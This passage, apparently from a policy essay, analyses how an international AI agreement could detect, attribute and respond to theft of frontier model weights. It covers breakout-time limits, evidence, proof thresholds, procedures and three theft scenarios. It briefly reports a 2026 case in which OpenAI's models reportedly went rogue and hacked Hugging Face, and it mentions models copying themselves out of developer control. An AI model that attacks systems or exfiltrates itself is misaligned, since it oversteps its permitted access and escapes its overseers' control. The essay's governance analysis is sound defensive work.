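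Suppose the parties estimate at signing that the nearest outsider needs 36 months to break out, and they want at least 12 months to respond. The CIA's experience suggests that the true figure may be half the lowest estimate, so they decide to keep the estimate at 24 months or more. They can then lose 12 months to a theft and still carry on.

| Event (illustrative) | Months lost | Nearest outsider's breakout time | Total lost since signing |
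|---|---|---|---|
| The parties sign | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| A small firm steals weights but remains further from breakout than another outsider | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| The nearest outsider steals weights | 5 | 31 | 5 |
| Outsiders find better training methods | 4 | 27 | 9 |
| The nearest outsider steals training code | 5 | 22 | 14 |

The last theft takes the total past 12 months, so the parties could no longer treat it as a bounded loss, although this theft sets them back no more than the earlier one and might seem tolerable if judged alone. They would have to choose a stronger response or regain some time, for instance by cutting off more of the outsider's chips. The better training methods count towards the total even though nobody stole them, because they shorten the parties' warning just as much.

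The table also shows that a freeze has one advantage, since an outsider gains almost nothing by stealing the same model again. Later losses come from new thieves, from other secrets such as training code, or from progress outside the agreement. After a first theft, the parties should therefore guard their training methods at least as carefully as the weights.

An outsider might read a published limit as permission to steal until the total runs out. The parties can reduce this temptation by imposing the fixed part of the sanctions after every theft, including those they can absorb. They should also say that the limit covers only warning time. Losing a model that can help kill large numbers of people is not a bounded loss, even if the thief is decades away from building a better one.

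The limit also depends on estimates that governments may be tempted to adjust. Gordin found that Americans who predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb in five years were still predicting five years in 1947 and 1949. If officials kept estimating that the nearest outsider was "about three years away", they would never reach any limit. A government that wanted to leave could instead exaggerate each loss. The parties would need to agree on the method of estimation before the first theft and record each forecast as a calendar date. If they predict in 2027 that an outsider could break out in 2030, the forecast in 2029 should be one year unless they can point to something that slowed the outsider down.

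## How should the agreement establish a theft and choose the response?

The parties have to agree that a theft has happened before they can respond to it. Most of the evidence will be on the victim's own machines, and the victim may have reasons to hide a theft, to disguise a gift of the weights as a theft, or to invent one.

### What the parties would have to prove

A complete case would show that a copy of the weights left the owner's machines, that a particular outsider now has it, and that no party to the agreement helped. The owner's network records are the best evidence that a copy left, because moving a 1,000-gigabyte file usually leaves traces. But a lack of traces is only weak evidence that no copy left, since an intruder can send the file in small pieces over several weeks or delete the records, and an employee can carry it out on a drive.

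Showing who has the stolen model is easier if the thief lets other people use it. A developer can train its model to give an odd, secret answer to a particular nonsense question, then put that question to the suspect's service. A general resemblance between the two models' answers isn't enough, because distillation can also produce one. The suspect's weight file would usually settle the matter, because separately trained models have unrelated weights, while a stolen model that had been trained a little further would still have most of its weights close to the originals.

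A government that runs the stolen model only in its own data centres exposes neither the model's outputs nor its weights, so the parties would need a spy or a defector. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for checking many kinds of claims about AI. The MIRI draft would have parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer from the thief's data centre could qualify for asylum, at least if the project broke the agreement's rules or posed a serious risk of human extinction.

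### How long detection and attribution take

Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of the timing, although neither was a confirmed theft of weights. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, recounts a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat gained access to the model the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month. This may be the contractor misuse that Anthropic ended within 90 minutes of learning of it, in which case nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed.

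In July, an intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the attack within days and disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The agents reconstructed the attacker's actions but did not identify the model behind them. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder said the company had already suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated.

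The investigators learned who was responsible within about a week because the culprit came forward. A government that had stolen weights would be unlikely to do that. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan in early July in which up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems and broke into at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security firm that analysed the attack could not determine which model the agents used.

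Public attribution to a state can take far longer. Lee also describes a group of Chinese contractors that had been operating since May 2018 and had clients in China's security services. The US Justice Department seized the group's domains in August 2026. American officials may have known about the group years earlier, but parties to an agreement would need evidence they could show each other.

The agreement's investigators should also have a suitable AI model ready before they need it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the company first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines.

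### Hidden, disguised and staged thefts

A company that reports a theft risks losing customers and paying fines, and its government has to admit a weakness to a rival. Both can keep quiet for a while because the original model still works. But the thief's breakout time starts at the theft, so a month of silence leaves the other parties with a month less warning.

A party could also give its weights to a friendly outsider, report them stolen, and let the outsider do work that the agreement forbids the party to do. It would be a warning sign if the outsider ran the model efficiently within days, because the weight file doesn't include the owner's software for serving it. A skilled thief might have stolen that software too, so this would justify an investigation but not a verdict.

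A party that wanted to leave the agreement could stage a theft of its own weights. Finke warns of a similar problem with agreements that loosen only if there are few AI incidents, because anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause more incidents. The simplest protection is a rule that reporting a theft never gives the victim more freedom to train.

The parties could also make it harder to fake evidence after the fact. Each developer could compute a short code from its security records every day and deposit the code with the agreement's technical body. The code would reveal nothing about the records, but records altered later would no longer match it. The codes would not expose a party that staged a break-in and recorded it at the time. Investigators would have to detect that through witnesses or intelligence about where the weights went.

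### How much proof each response needs

The parties can act on weak evidence if a mistake would do little harm. Let p be the probability that they have identified the right thief, B the benefit of acting if they have, and C the harm of acting if they haven't. Acting is better than waiting if

pB ≥ (1 − p)C, which gives p ≥ C/(B + C).

The table uses illustrative figures and sets B at 10 for every response.

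| Response | Harm if the parties have the wrong suspect (C) | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the suspect's rented computing accounts | 1 | 9% |
| Freeze its assets and restrict trade | 10 | 50% |
| Sabotage its data centre | 40 | 80% |
| Bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state | 990 | 99% |

The parties don't need a suspect to move the remaining weights somewhere safer, warn defenders or repair software, so they can start this work on the first day, while they are still arguing about who did it.

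They also have to agree on p. Finke points out that even when a condition is clearly defined, it may be hard to find evidence that every signatory trusts. American intelligence might be 85% sure of a culprit because of a source it can't reveal to Beijing. The MIRI draft makes this harder, because its technical body has to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Washington might therefore withhold its best evidence from that body. The agreement could compromise by letting each government give the technical body a probability and a summary of its evidence. Only the more dangerous responses would then require evidence that both governments can examine.

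### What the MIRI draft's procedure would do

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, any party can raise a concern about another. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too slow.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the concerned party can go to the executive council, which can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and both the inspected party and the requesting party have to approve the team. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action.

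This would work reasonably well against a party suspected of stealing weights. It would also let China ask the United States whether an American company had lost any, because concerns can cover an "ambiguous situation" as well as a breach.

But the 36-hour and five-day deadlines bind only parties. The council may ask an outside country for information, but that country can ignore the request. The rule on inspections refers to "the nation in which the site is present", which could mean any country, but a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. Parties are encouraged, but not required, to help find dangerous projects in outside countries. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they also don't have to enforce the ban against non-signatories, though they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

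The parties could set their own deadline for an outsider's reply and decide in advance how to interpret silence. In 1938, Britain and the United States treated Japan's refusal to describe its battleships as grounds for raising their own limit. Their suspicion about the ships was correct, but a refusal is weak evidence of theft because a government may be protecting other secrets in its data centres. Silence might reasonably raise the parties' confidence that a suspect is guilty from 40% to 55%. By the figures above, that would justify sanctions but not sabotage.

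None of the drafts covered so far names weight theft as a trigger. The closest provision in the MIRI draft is an emergency power that, if inaction would pose a security risk, lets the head of the technical body immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that parties must register, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

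Miotti's draft treaty would require parties to prepare and regularly test plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. The draft gives the example of withdrawing access through the owner's servers, which would not affect a thief who has a copy of the weights. Parties would also have to report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of using a highly dangerous AI system, but a veto there could prevent any action. The treaty leaves disputes between parties to negotiation and sets no deadline.

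A first warning could go through the planned US-Chinese incident channel, if the two governments agree that it covers theft. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Washington proposed the channel for AI incidents that could affect national security. A theft of frontier weights would fit that description.

### Security duties and penalties

No article of the MIRI draft requires a party to protect its model weights, so a party that lost them through carelessness would not have broken the agreement. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. The accompanying code of practice lists encryption, access controls, protection against insiders, simulated attacks and plans for responding to incidents.

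The code also covers models that copy themselves out of the developer's control. An AI agreement should do the same, because investigators may not know at first whether a person or a model moved the file.

The agreement could use RAND's five-level security scale as its standard. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable governments' hackers, and level 5 is meant to withstand their highest-priority ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, so requiring level 5 immediately would put both in breach. The parties could require level 3 at first and level 4 within, say, two years. A company that missed the deadline would have to move its best model to a more isolated site, even if that meant serving fewer customers. The agreement should also let the technical body adopt a newer standard, since attackers' methods will change.

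Checking these duties creates a risk, because an auditor who finds a weakness knows how to break in. American companies would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors look for weaknesses. Each country could instead use its own auditors and tell foreign observers whether a simulated attack succeeded, but not how.

Penalties for losing weights can discourage victims from reporting the loss. Suppose a company pays F if it reports a negligent loss and H if it hides the loss and others find out, which happens with probability d. Reporting is cheaper if

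F < dH.

If F is $100 million and d is 20%, H has to exceed $500 million. If companies that report within 24 hours pay only $20 million, H has to exceed $100 million. But the smaller fine gives companies less reason to spend money on security.

The parties can avoid most of this conflict by punishing poor security before a theft happens. A company that failed an audit would face a penalty whether or not anyone had stolen its weights, so it could not escape the penalty by hiding a theft. The agreement could then be lenient with victims that report promptly and very severe with those that conceal a theft. A government that helped with the concealment should face a separate penalty, such as more intrusive inspections or a smaller allowance of new chips.

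### Who decides, and how quickly

Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could block a finding that it had passed weights to a friend. Excluding the victim from the vote would not help, because the other country would then decide alone.

It would be better to reverse the rule for questions of fact, so that the technical body's finding stands unless both governments reject it. The World Trade Organization has had such a rule since 1995. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to give up their vetoes over sanctions or force, but they might accept the reversed rule for findings and for measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo.

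Measures of that kind could take effect automatically, which would show each party that the others were still cooperating when confidence mattered most. Governments also couldn't hesitate over an automatic response, as Washington did over adding DeepSeek to its trade blacklist. But anyone who can fake the trigger can set off the response. Automatic steps should therefore only tighten security or restrict the suspect, while any step that loosens the parties' limits or risks a war should require a decision by both governments.

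One possible procedure runs as follows, with the days counted from when the owner first suspects a theft.

| Deadline | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The owner reports the suspected theft and secures its remaining copies. Cloud companies search for the file. | Automatic |
| Day 7 | The technical body publishes a first estimate of whether a theft occurred and who did it. If p is at least 9% for an outsider, cloud companies close its accounts. | Automatic, unless both governments object |
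| Day 30 | The technical body updates its estimate. If p is at least 50%, a fixed set of sanctions begins. Account closures end unless the parties renew them. | Fixed sanctions automatic, anything heavier by consensus |
| Within 3 days of evidence that the thief is preparing a successor model | The governments meet to consider sabotage or a limited loosening of their own limits. | Consensus |

The deadlines are a compromise. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a week is enough to work out what an intruder did, though often not who it was. Thirty days may still be too short to identify the thief with confidence, but a year would be too long, because the thief in the earlier illustration passed the frozen frontier in eight months.

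### Escape clauses with a price and an end date

If the parties do let a member exceed a limit after a theft, they need to keep the exception from becoming permanent. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a similar problem in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments face unpredictable pressure at home to protect an industry. An escape clause lets a government under heavy pressure break its promise temporarily, accept a penalty that everyone agreed on beforehand, and then return to cooperating.

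If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, governments use it so often that the agreement achieves little. When the penalty is too high, they hardly use the clause, and a government under extreme pressure may bring down the whole agreement. Governments accept the penalty without being forced because they want to keep the others' cooperation. The institution's main job is to confirm that a government has met the penalty.

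An AI agreement could let a party under attack train a defensive model beyond the normal limit. In return, the party could accept extra inspectors and turn off some of its other chips for a year. These conditions would be burdensome enough to discourage a government with a weak case, but less burdensome than leaving the agreement.

However, an end date is not enough, because a model remains after permission to train it has expired, unlike a tariff, which stops working when a government lifts it. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 200,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, roughly 1,500 times the draft's cap on a new training run. The exception would need its own limit on FLOP, and the parties would have to decide beforehand who could keep and use the model.

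Barbara Koremenos's research on treaties supports putting a time limit on the rules themselves. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), she argued that governments unsure of how an agreement's benefits will be divided can sign for a limited period and renegotiate after learning more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Nobody knows how much a stolen model will speed up AI research a few years from now, so the parties could review their theft clause at the conferences that the MIRI draft schedules every three years.

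Finke sees a danger in expiry dates, because anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to act. A hostile government could publish stolen weights a week before the vote. The parties can reduce this risk by keeping the old clause in force until they agree on a new one.

### Offering the thief membership

If the thief joins the agreement, the rules on inspections and clarification apply to it too. The MIRI draft would give it a strong reason to join, because normally only parties can buy AI chips. The new member would have 120 days to declare its larger chip clusters and would have to let inspectors check how it used them. Nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights, but inspectors could see whether it was training a successor in any declared data centre.

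A state could steal first and join later, and so get both the weights and the chips. A waiting period would make this less attractive. Suppose membership is worth $5 billion a year to a state and the stolen model is worth $8 billion in total. If thieves have to wait two years longer than honest applicants to buy chips, stealing first costs $10 billion in lost benefits, so joining at once is the better choice. The fixed sanctions would add to that cost.

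India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test before the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it, in 2008, from the ban on nuclear exports to countries without full inspections. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons. The exemption brought more of its nuclear industry under inspection, but it also gave other governments reason to think they might eventually win acceptance without disarming.

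A former thief that joins also shouldn't get every benefit of membership at once. The MIRI draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a state could join, build factories and then withdraw. Selling this equipment to a former thief would require the council's consensus, and a recent theft would be a good reason to refuse.

### One procedure, three thefts

Suppose first that a small state without nuclear weapons steals the model. It has 20,000 chips in one place and rents 30,000 more. The model's owner notices an odd transfer ten days later and reports it. By day 7 of the procedure, the technical body thinks there is a 30% chance that this state is responsible, and cloud companies close its accounts, leaving it only its own chips. By day 30, a defector's evidence has raised the estimate to 70%. The fixed sanctions begin, and the parties offer the state membership after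 a two-year wait.

This state would need about eight months to pass the frozen frontier, so the parties still have more than six months to watch for a successor. They can absorb the theft if the model isn't very dangerous when only a few copies are running and they have warning time to spare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that automating banned research would usually take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. The thief now has both, so the parties should concentrate on keeping it from getting more chips. If they learn that it is preparing to train a successor, they would need better evidence before resorting to sabotage, because the 70% estimate is too low to justify it.

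The procedure is too slow to prevent cyberattacks in the first few weeks. It also fails if the owner takes six months to notice the theft, because the day-30 decision would come only about a month before the thief passed the frontier. If the state were a close partner of one of the two governments, that government could block any response beyond the automatic measures.

Now suppose the thief has nuclear weapons and 500,000 chips. It can run 31,250 copies, half as many as the parties. If it also needs four months of research, its final training run takes about five days, compared with four months for the small state. The parties can close its accounts, impose the fixed sanctions and strengthen their defences. But the thief has little need for rented chips, and it can retaliate against anyone who attacks its data centres.

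The rule of waiting for signs of a successor also fails here. A thief with 20,000 chips would be visibly training for months, but one with 500,000 could finish before the governments had met and agreed on a response. They would have to act on evidence of the research that comes before the training run, which is much harder to see from abroad.

A state with that many chips could probably have reached the frontier on its own, so the best response is to negotiate its membership on good terms. These could include a seat on the executive council, which the MIRI draft allows to expand. A two-year wait for chips would matter little to a state that already has half a million. If the talks failed, the parties would have to decide within weeks whether to loosen their own limits together, and the procedure can only ensure that they meet in time to discuss it.

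In the third case, an unknown group posts the weights online. The owner can confirm the theft within hours by comparing the published file with its own. Because the group is unknown, members of the agreement can't sanction it or offer it membership. Hosting services remove the file, cloud companies look for customers running it, and defenders start using the model to find flaws in their own software. The technical body also recalculates the breakout time of every outsider that could use the weights.

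The head of the technical body could use the 30-day emergency power to lower the registration threshold for clusters from 16 H100s to eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision. This would catch fewer users than it might seem, because someone could compress each of the model's trillion weights to half a byte. The file would then be about 500 gigabytes and fit on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory.

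This is also the easiest theft to stage, because a party that wanted the agreement to fail could publish its own model anonymously. Doing so would not give it the right to train a larger model, which removes one motive, but it might hope that the other parties would panic and leave. If the published model could help someone cause mass deaths, the parties would have to control who runs AI models as well as who trains them. The procedure does not give them that power, so they would have to negotiate it while people were already downloading the model.
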